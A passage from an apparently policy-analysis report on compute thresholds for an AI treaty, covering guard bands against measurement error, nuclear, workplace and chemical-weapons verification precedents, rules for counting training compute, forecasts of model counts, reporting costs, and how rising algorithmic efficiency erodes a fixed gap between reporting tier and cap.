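Because of this margin, a company could cross the threshold in good faith without reporting. Suppose training a model will take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer estimates 9.5 × 10^24. The estimate is within the permitted 30%, so the developer has no duty to notify until its running total shows that the estimate was wrong. The European Union can tolerate this because the only consequence is a late notice. The Commission can also ask for more information about models well below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who sells access to a general-purpose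 model, which usually means one above 10^23 FLOP, must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including details of the computing resources used, though some open-source models are exempt.

A compute cap can't rely on late notices as a reporting tier can, because the developer may already have the forbidden model by then. If a treaty gave developers a 30% margin at the cap, the effective cap would be 30% higher. Drafters could instead require developers to keep their estimate plus its margin of error below the cap, which would put the burden of measurement error on the party with the best data. The bigger problem with an overshoot would be that governments would argue over whether it was a violation. The overshoot alone would hardly change the danger, because nobody knows within a factor of ten where the danger begins.

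### The minimum gap

C is the cap, R the tier and g the gap, as in the warning-time formula. Suppose a run will actually use C operations. Runs often exceed their plan. If v is the factor by which this one will overrun, the developer plans to use only C/v. The developer's estimate of C/v is also off by a random factor. Errors in these formulas multiply, so it makes sense to treat the logarithm of that factor as normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

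The developer fails to report if its estimate falls below R. To catch the run with a chosen level of confidence, the gap must be at least:

g ≥ e^(zσ) × v

Here z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the confidence level (1.645 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%). This margin below the limit is called a *guard band*, and it is meant to keep measurement error from hiding a breach.

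Suppose estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth 95% of the time. Then σ is ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.35. (The divisor is 1.96 because this range allows for errors in both directions, whereas z covers only underestimates, which can let a run go unreported.) At 95% confidence, the gap must be e^(1.645 × 0.35), or about 1.8. If estimates are only within a factor of three, σ is 0.56 and the gap must be about 2.5. The table shows other cases, and its last column adds a 50% overrun to the figures for 99% confidence.

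| Estimates are within this factor 95% of the time | Gap for 95% confidence | Gap for 99% | Gap for 99.9% | Gap for 99% with a 50% overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.5x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 1.8x | 2.3x | 3.0x | 3.4x |
| 3 | 2.5x | 3.7x | 5.7x | 5.5x |
| 5 | 3.9x | 6.8x | 12.6x | 10.1x |

Measurement error requires a gap of more than tenfold only if it is as large as a factor of five. If the error is a factor of two, a hundredfold gap would be 13 standard deviations wide, so the drafts' gaps need another justification, such as the years of notice described earlier.

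The right confidence level depends on how much harm a missed run could do. At 95%, one in twenty of the runs that were going to reach the cap would go unreported. That might be acceptable for a rule that only gathered information, but anyone who thinks a single run could be catastrophic would want at least 99.9%. At that level the formula becomes less trustworthy, because it assumes very large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. It also doesn't allow for blunders, such as counting all of a model's parameters when only a few are active. Both problems are a reason to choose a gap of five or ten rather than two or three.

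The overrun, v, depends partly on what the plan includes. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. A developer that planned only for the first 80% would use 1.25 times the compute it planned. The highest figure for fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was about 14% of the compute for the main run. An overrun of 50% is therefore a cautious assumption for developers who train in the usual way, but it may be too low for those who rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The drafters can reduce v by requiring developers to update their estimates during the run, as the European Union does.

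The formula also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could calculate its compute both ways and submit the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would prevent this by requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. A large difference between the two would also be a sign to the authority that something was wrong.

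A treaty could also allow for measurement error by requiring developers to state a range for each run's compute and to declare any run for which the top of that range reached the tier. The authority could then choose a narrower gap, but it would have to check whether developers' ranges were honest.

### The nuclear test limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons (equal to 150,000 tons of TNT). Each government had to estimate the size of the other's tests mainly from a distance, using the magnitude of the seismic waves. In the 1980s the American government put the error at about a factor of two, meaning that a Soviet test it estimated at 150 kilotons had a 95% chance of being between 75 and 300 kilotons.

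By the formula above, an error of that size needs a guard band of 1.8x. A treaty that gave inspectors access to every test estimated at 84 kilotons or more would have caught 95% of the tests that really reached the limit. The 1974 treaty had no such lower threshold. Instead, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

That did not prevent a dispute. In January 1984 Ronald Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought American officials were using a conversion that suited the Nevada test site. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of the energy through, so a Soviet explosion would look larger than an American one of the same yield. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology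 Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

A wider margin would have helped with the random scatter in the readings, but the difference between the two sites shifted the readings of every Soviet test in the same direction. The negotiators had foreseen this in 1974 and agreed to exchange the yields and locations of some past tests, so that each side could calibrate its conversion for the other's rock. The exchange would take place only once both governments ratified the treaty, which did not happen until 1990. In 1988, each side measured one explosion at the other's test site.

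The treaty's 1990 protocol added lower thresholds. If one side planned a test above 35 kilotons, the other could send inspectors to the site. Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield there, for example by lowering a cable into the ground near the weapon and timing the shock wave as it crushed the cable. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit was about 4.3 times the first threshold and 3 times the second. With seismic errors of a factor of two, a threshold at one-third of the limit would catch about 99.9% of tests that reached the limit.

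The protocol used the planned yield that the testing side declared, and its weapon designers could presumably estimate that yield more accurately than a distant seismologist could. The negotiators therefore left more room than error alone required, though much less than a factor of ten.

### The workplace action level

The United States Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a harmful substance workers may breathe in over an eight-hour day. For many substances it also sets a lower *action level*. Reaching the action level is allowed, but the employer must then measure workers' exposure regularly and offer medical checks to those who are often exposed.

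| Rule | Lower threshold | Limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, on-site inspection | 35 kilotons | 150 kilotons | 4.3x |
| Nuclear tests, on-site measurement of yield | 50 kilotons | 150 kilotons | 3x |
| Benzene in workplace air | 0.5 parts per million | 1 part per million | 2x |
| Silica dust in workplace air | 25 micrograms per cubic metre | 50 micrograms per cubic metre | 2x |
| Lead in workplace air | 30 micrograms per cubic metre | 50 micrograms per cubic metre | 1.7x |

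OSHA requires benzene measurements to be accurate to within 25%, with 95% confidence. By the guard-band formula, an error of that size requires a gap of only about 1.2x. Most of the gap between the action level and the exposure limit is there because exposure changes from day to day, and an employer may have measured on a day when it was unusually low.

In the 1970s statisticians at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, worked out how much room this needs. They wanted an employer with one reading below the action level to be 95% confident that the worker would exceed the limit on no more than 5% of days. If σ_d is the spread of the logarithm of daily exposure and σ_m that of the measurement error, the required gap is:

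g = e^(1.645 × σ_d + 1.645 × √(σ_d² + σ_m²))

The first term keeps 95% of days below the limit. The second allows for the chance that the employer measured on a day of low exposure or got a low reading. If exposure typically varies by a factor of 1.22 from day to day and instrument readings vary by about 10%, the gap is almost exactly a factor of two.

Exposure often varies more than that. If it typically varies by a factor of 1.5, the formula gives a gap of 3.9, and if the factor is 2, the gap is almost 10. An action level of half the limit is therefore too lenient for workplaces with very uneven exposure. OSHA still set the action level at about half the limit for most substances, which at least gives employers a simple rule.

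A compute treaty has a similar problem. Once a developer keeps good logs, the error in counting the compute a run has already used may be smaller than the uncertainty about how far the run will depart from its plan. But the authority can monitor a run as it happens, whereas OSHA cannot monitor every worker every day.

In both precedents, crossing the lower threshold leads to better measurement. When one side planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other gained the right to measure it on site, and an employer who gets a reading above the action level must measure again. If a report under a compute treaty gave the authority access to the chip logs, the gap would only need to cover the error in the developer's first estimate. If reports led to no further checks, the authority would have to rely on that estimate, and a larger gap would give it little extra assurance that the run would stay under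 the cap.

### What counts as training

Two developers who measure the same model's compute perfectly can still report very different figures if they count different operations. The difference can be far larger than any measurement error.

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go, learned by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, searching for each good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11, so including the search makes the total more than 500 times larger. They would include it because the moves were useful only for training that version of the program. A gap wide enough to cover disagreement over whether to count the search would have to be 500x, and a developer whose method used even more search relative to training could still get round it.

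The European Commission starts from a general rule that companies should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then makes a number of choices:

- *Synthetic data* (training examples that another model has generated) counts if it is not publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. It does not have to count the compute behind public synthetic data.
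- Failed experiments do not count if the developer discards the results and only learns from them.
- *Distillation* means training a model to imitate a larger one. The developer does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model.
- In reinforcement learning, the compute that trained a separate model to score the attempts does not count.
- If a developer builds on the parameters of an existing model, it must count the compute that trained them.

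The last rule stops a developer from training a model to just below a threshold, declaring it finished, and then continuing the training as a new project. For some models assembled from existing ones, Erben and colleagues would use a more lenient rule. If a developer combined ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would count only the largest, because combining models adds less ability than the sum of their compute suggests. Under the Commission's rule, the total would be 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that their version might let developers hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

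They also disagree with the Commission about synthetic data. They would generally leave it out of the count, because anyone can reuse it for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They accept that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

The exclusion for distillation causes the most trouble for a cap, because a developer could train a small model to imitate a much more capable one, and the small model's official total would then be a poor guide to its abilities. Aguirre's proposal therefore counts the larger model's training too. Even without that rule, a cap on all new training would partly solve the problem, since nobody could legally train a new large model for small ones to imitate. But developers could still train small models to imitate large ones that existed when the cap began.

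A low reporting tier helps somewhat with failed experiments. As with trials of new methods, the authority would hear of any experiment above the tier, even if none of its compute counted towards the final model.

A treaty should use the same counting rules at both thresholds. The European Commission uses a narrower definition of compute at its lower threshold than at its higher one. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, at 10^23 FLOP, a company counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To decide whether it poses systemic risk, at 10^25 FLOP, the company counts all compute that adds to the model's capabilities. The thresholds are nominally a hundredfold apart, but the real gap is smaller for a model that needed a lot of private synthetic data. If a treaty mixed definitions this way, a developer could pass the cap under the wide definition while still below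 the reporting tier under the narrow one.

Developers will also adapt to the rules. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages training methods that satisfy its wording but not its purpose, and they expect regulators will need to revise the list often. They suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The developer of such a model might have left some compute out of the declaration or found a more efficient way to train.

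## How many runs a lower tier catches and what reporting costs

The earlier notice that a hundredfold gap buys has a price, which is a stream of reports about runs that were never going to reach the cap. The burden is roughly:

load = number of reportable runs × cost of each report

Lowering the tier increases the number of runs that must be reported. It also makes each report more expensive relative to the run it describes, unless drafters require less reporting for small runs than for large ones.

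### Forecasts of the number of large models

A reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP produced very little paperwork in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends that threshold partly because only a few companies could train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year. Two forecasts from that year suggest how quickly this will change.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models would exceed various thresholds by the end of each year up to 2028. They began with all the computing power in use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth in training compute that they found in Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2017 to 2023 and another researcher's 3.4-fold estimate based on chip supply, which they weighted three times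 as heavily. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this computing power on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models and to research experiments.

Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that models of one size would together receive about ten times as much compute as models a tenth as large, as they had in the past. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table shows the median number of models above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

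| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 | 3 (0–8) |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold also grows from year to year. If the tier were always a tenth of the largest run so far, the median would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the intervals were wide. For 2023, the interval for models above 10^23 FLOP ran from 36 to 128, and the real count was 54. Their result for the end of 2024 is more encouraging. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. They had not fitted the method to that year's data, although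 they had fixed the size of its largest model in advance.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money invested in its chips by their performance per dollar and by the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are spread below the largest in the same pattern as in past years. The median projection is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The number of models above 10^27 FLOP starts growing about a year later and passes 100 by 2030.

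The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, with 24 models above 10^26 in one and about 30 in the other. They differ more for the end of 2027, when Epoch AI's forecast of 80 is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval of 27 to 81. Both teams used the same database, so the forecasts are not independent.

Even the counts of existing models are rough. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not be sure about. It had high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33. Where developers had disclosed too little, it often inferred a language model's compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

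Kumar and Manning warn that their numbers may overstate how many models the European and American rules cover, because neither government would regulate, for example, a model released only in China. A global treaty would cover such models, so the forecasts suit a treaty better in that respect.

### What each tenfold step adds

If models of one size receive ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth as large, there are about equally many of each. Each tenfold reduction in the reporting tier then adds about the same number of reports. Kumar and Manning's results for runs close to the largest one fit this pattern, with a median of 6 to 8 models a year within a factor of about 3 of the largest, 14 to 16 within a factor of 10, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30.

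With a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 2026, a reporting tier starting at 10^26 would catch about 15 new models below the cap that year, and lowering the tier to 10^25 would add about another 15. We get these estimates by subtracting one of their medians from another. In the third column of the next table, we extrapolate at the same rate of about 15 models per factor of ten in compute.

| Tier (FLOP) | Gap | Reports a year, if every tenfold range has equally many models | Reports a year, if smaller models are more common |
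|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10x | 15 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 100x | 30 | 62 |
| 10^24 | 1,000x | 45 | 212 |

The last column corrects for small models missing from Epoch AI's database. The database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or cost a lot to train, and small models often don't qualify. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. It therefore warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more at thresholds that far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning suggest assuming that small models receive a larger share of compute than the database shows. In their strongest correction, models ten times larger receive only 3.2 times as much compute in total, so each tenfold range has 3.2 times as many models as the one above it.

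The actual counts look more like the last column. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 and at least 324 above 10^23. As a rule of thumb, lowering the tier tenfold roughly triples the number of reports, and lowering it a hundredfold multiplies them by about ten.

The same rule gives about 1,000 models above MIRI's tier of 10^22 by mid-2025. That is plausible, since *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) had already found hundreds at that scale by early 2024. It also confirmed 81 models above 10^23 and listed 86 more that might exceed it.

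These figures all count published models, whereas a treaty would require reports on training runs. Rahman and colleagues note that some laboratories may train large models without announcing them. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it as one model, but MIRI's draft would require a separate report for any post-training run above 10^22 FLOP. Experiments could add far more reports. Before training a model at MIRI's cap, a developer might make ten pilot runs, each with 1% of the final compute. The pilots would together use only a tenth as much compute as the final run, but the authority would receive 11 reports instead of one.

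Hardware does little to limit the number of reports at this scale. A thousand H100s can finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in 2.8 hours, or more than 3,000 such runs in a year. The load therefore depends on how many experiments developers would still run if each one needed approval. MIRI's ban on much AI research would lower that number, but its cap would raise it, because companies that now train far above 10^24 would have to move their work into the reporting band. Thousands of reports a year seem possible under MIRI's thresholds, compared with a few dozen under a cap of 10^27 with the same hundredfold gap, so the band's position affects the load more than its width does.

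### What a report costs a developer

The lightest reports are little more than a notice. The European Union asks for a compute figure and some supporting information within two weeks, and Aguirre's example requires only registration. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the reporting duty on cloud companies in the 2023 American executive order applied only to clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s with fast connections between the chips. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so very few sites would have qualified. A report on a site also covers any number of runs.

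MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is at the other extreme. Besides requiring the code, supervised access to data and on-site approval, it would let the technical body request any other documents and refuse the run if its staff did not get enough access to the data.

Much of this work is the same whatever the size of the run. If preparing the file took two people a week and cost $10,000 in salaries, it would add 1% to the cost of a million-dollar run at MIRI's cap and double the cost of a $10,000 run at its reporting tier. At Aguirre's tier of 10^25 FLOP, it would add about 0.1%.

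A university department, a start-up or an ordinary company that wants a model for its own documents could afford a $10,000 run. Academic developers are still rare at 10^23 FLOP. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed, companies alone built 71 and universities alone built two. Runs that cost a tenth as much would presumably involve many more academics. The developers of the 81 models worked in 18 countries, so inspectors would have to travel widely. Reporting would also affect developers who publish their models more than it would affect most others. The public could download 38 of the 81 models, and 86% of those 38 used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which is inside MIRI's band.

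In a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models, it makes more sense to reduce the duties for small runs than to exempt small developers. A ten-person company that trains with 9 × 10^23 FLOP is as close to MIRI's cap as a large company that does the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a threshold based on the number of employees, which could reduce the duties of companies that lack the staff to comply, but its main advice is to choose thresholds that match the purpose of the rule.

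Waiting for approval can be a bigger burden than paperwork. A researcher with 16 H100s might do five week-long runs of 10^22 FLOP each, choosing each experiment based on the last. If each approval takes 30 days, as the version of the draft on If Anyone Builds It allows, the project takes more than six months. The agency could approve the whole series at once, but only if the researcher could describe the later experiments in advance.

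Developers also risk losing trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors review code and data at the facility or through a secure system, with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. The rules are meant to protect personal, medical, banking and classified information as well as commercial secrets. They would make copying difficult, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas they had seen.

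How much this matters depends on what else the treaty forbids. Under MIRI's list of approved techniques, a developer's training methods would contain few secrets, and it would mainly need to protect its data. If the treaty let research continue, inspectors doing a full code review would see each company's newest methods, so companies would have a much stronger reason to resist a low tier.

### Whether too many reports hide the important ones

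The authority needs people who can read training code, and AI companies want to hire the same people. If one American and one Chinese inspector each spent a week on every report, the 15 reports a year from a tenfold gap below a cap of 10^27 would require less than one full-time inspector. Reviewing 212 reports a year would require about nine, and 3,000 would require about 130. With only ten inspectors, the two assigned to each of those 3,000 reports would have less than a day for it.

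Kumar and Manning worry that governments will underestimate the number of models and fail to hire enough staff. Extra reports could also make the important ones harder to recognise. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses this problem in money laundering. American banks must file a report when a transaction looks suspicious, and the government uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. Banks have paid fines of $24 million to $50 million for failing to report, but they are not fined for reporting innocent customers.

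In the model, a bank examines a transaction and gets either a high or a low signal, which is correct with probability δ. If a share α of all transactions are criminal, the chance that one with a high signal is criminal is:

β = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

Suppose 1% of transactions are criminal and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal has an 8.3% chance of being criminal, and one with a low signal has about a 0.1% chance. The bank can only choose whether to file a report, and can't tell the government everything it knows about a customer. It will file whenever the fine it expects for not filing is greater than the cost of filing.

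Suppose that a report costs $100 and that the government would discover one in ten of the crimes that banks failed to report. If the fine is above about $12,000, the bank will report the transactions with high signals, and one report in 12 will involve a crime. If the fine is above about $890,000, the bank will report every transaction. Only one report in 100 will then involve a crime, the same share as among all transactions, so the government learns nothing from the reports.

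Takáts would lower the fines and charge banks a small fee for each report, because each extra report makes the others less informative. He points out that American fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions fell over the same period, although estimates of money laundering stayed about the same. These facts fit his model, but prosecutors might have changed their priorities for other reasons.

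A compute treaty could create the same incentive if it punished missing reports severely but did not punish needless ones. A developer planning a run of 4 × 10^21 FLOP might report it to be safe. MIRI's draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which gives developers a strong reason for caution.

But the model describes compute reports poorly in one important respect. A compute report states the size of the run, so the authority can begin with the largest. Takáts distinguishes reports based on a bank's suspicion from those required by a fixed rule, such as the reports American banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000. His model covers only the first kind, and a compute tier is a fixed rule. Fixed rules have a different weakness, because people can stay just below the line. Money launderers split large deposits into small ones,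 and a developer might try to split a training run.

There is also some evidence against the crying-wolf effect for suspicion-based reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections with banks that had not been inspected. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authority took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The study covers only one country and examines inspections, not very large fines, but it suggests that an authority can press for more reports without making them useless.

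The objection still holds only because inspectors' time is short. If a treaty requires the same review for every run in the band, inspectors spend most of their time on the smallest runs, because those are the most common.

### Light duties low in the band

Kumar and Manning think governments can respond to the growing number of models either by excluding some or by reducing the burden for less risky models while hiring more staff. A treaty could reduce the burden by dividing the band between the reporting tier and the cap. Developers would only have to register runs near the tier, and inspectors would fully review runs near the cap.

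The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar system for listed chemicals that have peaceful uses but could help someone make a weapon. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets one threshold above which a government must declare a site and a higher one above which international inspectors may visit it routinely. Both thresholds apply to a year's activity at one site.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Ratio |
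|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, with a special mark | 1 kg | 10 kg | 10x |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 10x |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 10x |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 6.7x |

A declaration for a Schedule 2 site lists its owner, location, activities and capacity, and how much of each chemical it handled and why, but not the company's processes or recipes. Inspectors at a larger site can look at records and equipment and take samples, but a visit normally lasts no more than 96 hours and no site receives more than two routine visits a year. The inspectorate gives 48 hours' notice and chooses sites so that nobody can predict when it will come.

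Governments also declare a whole year's planned activity at once, at least 60 days before the year begins. If a plant later plans more, its government must declare the addition at least five days before it starts. A compute treaty could remove most of the paperwork and waiting by using the same method in the lower part of the band. A university would register the 20 small runs it expected to make next year on one form, and add an unplanned run with five days' notice.

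Fully reviewing only the largest runs could save a lot of labor. In the example above, with a cap of 10^27 and a tier of 10^24, there are 212 reports a year. If two inspectors spent a week on every report, the work would take 424 person-weeks. If they fully reviewed only the 15 runs above 10^26, and one person spent a day checking each of the other 197 registrations, it would take about 70. Full review would start at a tenth of the cap, far enough below it to allow for the measurement errors discussed earlier. Registrations below 10^26 would still give years of notice about who was getting close to the cap.

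The chemical precedent supports dividing the band, but it doesn't show how wide the band should be. Companies may legally make any quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical for peaceful purposes, so the tenfold ratio is between the declaration and inspection thresholds, and there is no cap above them. Even with the higher threshold, most declared industrial sites in each country are eligible for inspection, according to DESNZ, the British department that carries out the convention. A higher inspection threshold would probably exempt a larger share of cases in a compute treaty, since small training runs are much more common than large ones.

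Inspectors can visit a chemical plant months after production and still compare its stocks with its records. A finished AI model may already have spread by then, so a run near the cap needs review before it starts. Annual declarations and later checks suit only runs that would do little harm if the authority reacted too late.

The main objection to light registration is that the authority would learn little about new methods, which developers usually try first on small models. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could then use a forbidden technique low in the band without anyone reading its code. Random audits, like the unpredictable chemical inspections, would partly solve this. Fully reviewing one in ten of the 197 registered runs would take about 40 more person-weeks, bringing the total to about 110. A developer that used a forbidden technique in ten registered runs would face a 65% chance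 of at least one audit. For a single run the chance would be 10%, so the authority could audit more often where a run was unusually large for its developer or where the stated purpose made little sense.

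## How more efficient training weakens a fixed gap

Lighter duties for small runs make sense only while small runs are harmless, and each year developers get more capability out of the same compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks. Researchers call this gain *algorithmic efficiency*, although part of it comes from better data. They usually express it as a yearly factor, a. If a is 3, a developer can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

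### What weakens, and when

Suppose first that governments leave both thresholds alone. The cap is still a hundred times the tier, so the gap leaves as much time to respond and as much room for measurement error as before. What changes is the runs that nobody reports. After t years, a run at the tier, R, produces a model as good as one that would have taken R × a^t FLOP at the start. It matches a run at the original cap when a^t equals the gap, g, which happens after:

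t = ln g / ln a

Governments might instead lower the cap every year to keep the best legal model from improving, but leave the tier unchanged. The gap then shrinks to g / a^t and disappears after the same number of years. With MIRI's thresholds and a threefold yearly gain, the cap would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Early in the fifth year it would drop below the tier, and the reporting requirement would then apply only to illegal runs.

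| Yearly efficiency gain | Years for a tenfold gap | Years for a hundredfold gap | Years for a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Drafters gain little time by widening the gap if training efficiency improves quickly. Making the gap ten times wider adds 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3x a year, but only about seven months if it improves 60x a year.

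If the cap falls while the reporting tier stays fixed, the gap becomes too narrow well before it closes. A gap of about fivefold is a cautious minimum that allows for measurement error and a modest overrun. A hundredfold gap shrinks to fivefold in 2.7 years if the cap falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in 13 months if it falls by a factor of 16. A tenfold gap shrinks to fivefold in under eight months even at the slower rate.

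If neither threshold moves, enforcement will be difficult by the end of the period in the table. Sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to reach MIRI's tier, so a single one takes about 117 days. By then, anyone with one H100 could repeat in that time what had once taken a run at the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Barnett thinks that limits on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

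A model that matches the original cap isn't necessarily dangerous, because drafters may have set the cap below the dangerous level. If a dangerous model would have taken s times the cap when the treaty began, and training becomes a times more efficient each year, legal runs become dangerous after ln s / ln a years under a fixed cap. With a gap of g between the cap and a fixed reporting tier, unreported runs become dangerous after ln (s × g) / ln a years. With a tenfold margin, a hundredfold gap and a threefold yearly gain, this takes 2.1 years for legal runs and 6.3 years for unreported ones. If neither threshold moves, the cap therefore fails before the tier, and the gap sets the delay between the two failures. During that delay, the authority can still see the dangerous runs and, if it has the power to refuse approval, stop them.

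### Three estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) is the source of the figure that most treaty drafters cite. The study used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard text datasets, to fit scaling laws that allowed for better methods over time. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. The study covers only *pre-training*, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

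A year and a half later, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used a much wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. They then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

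Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimates of k come from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of one generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in size, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of b. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

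The answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The first two generations of Llama give estimates of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the confidence intervals together run from 1x to 50x. When extra compute seems to add little capability, as it does for Llama 3.1, the equation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

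MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median rate of decline across the levels is 16x a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels had the best data is 57x, rounded up to 60x in the title.

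Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached with a great deal of compute, about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. When a commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were largely responsible for the results, the author removed both, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x.

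Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in 2025 and estimated that training efficiency improved about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 400x. They put the result in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. MIRI's author replied that the method at least used more models than their main one. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the compute, which implies roughly 40x a year. His overall estimate for the following year was lower, at 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2x and 200x.

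Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and guesses 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but it admits that the guess could easily change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, uses a lower figure of 3.2x. That figure comes from the falling price of running openly released models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The price of running a model isn't the cost of training one, but the figure is some evidence against the highest estimates.

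### Why the estimates differ

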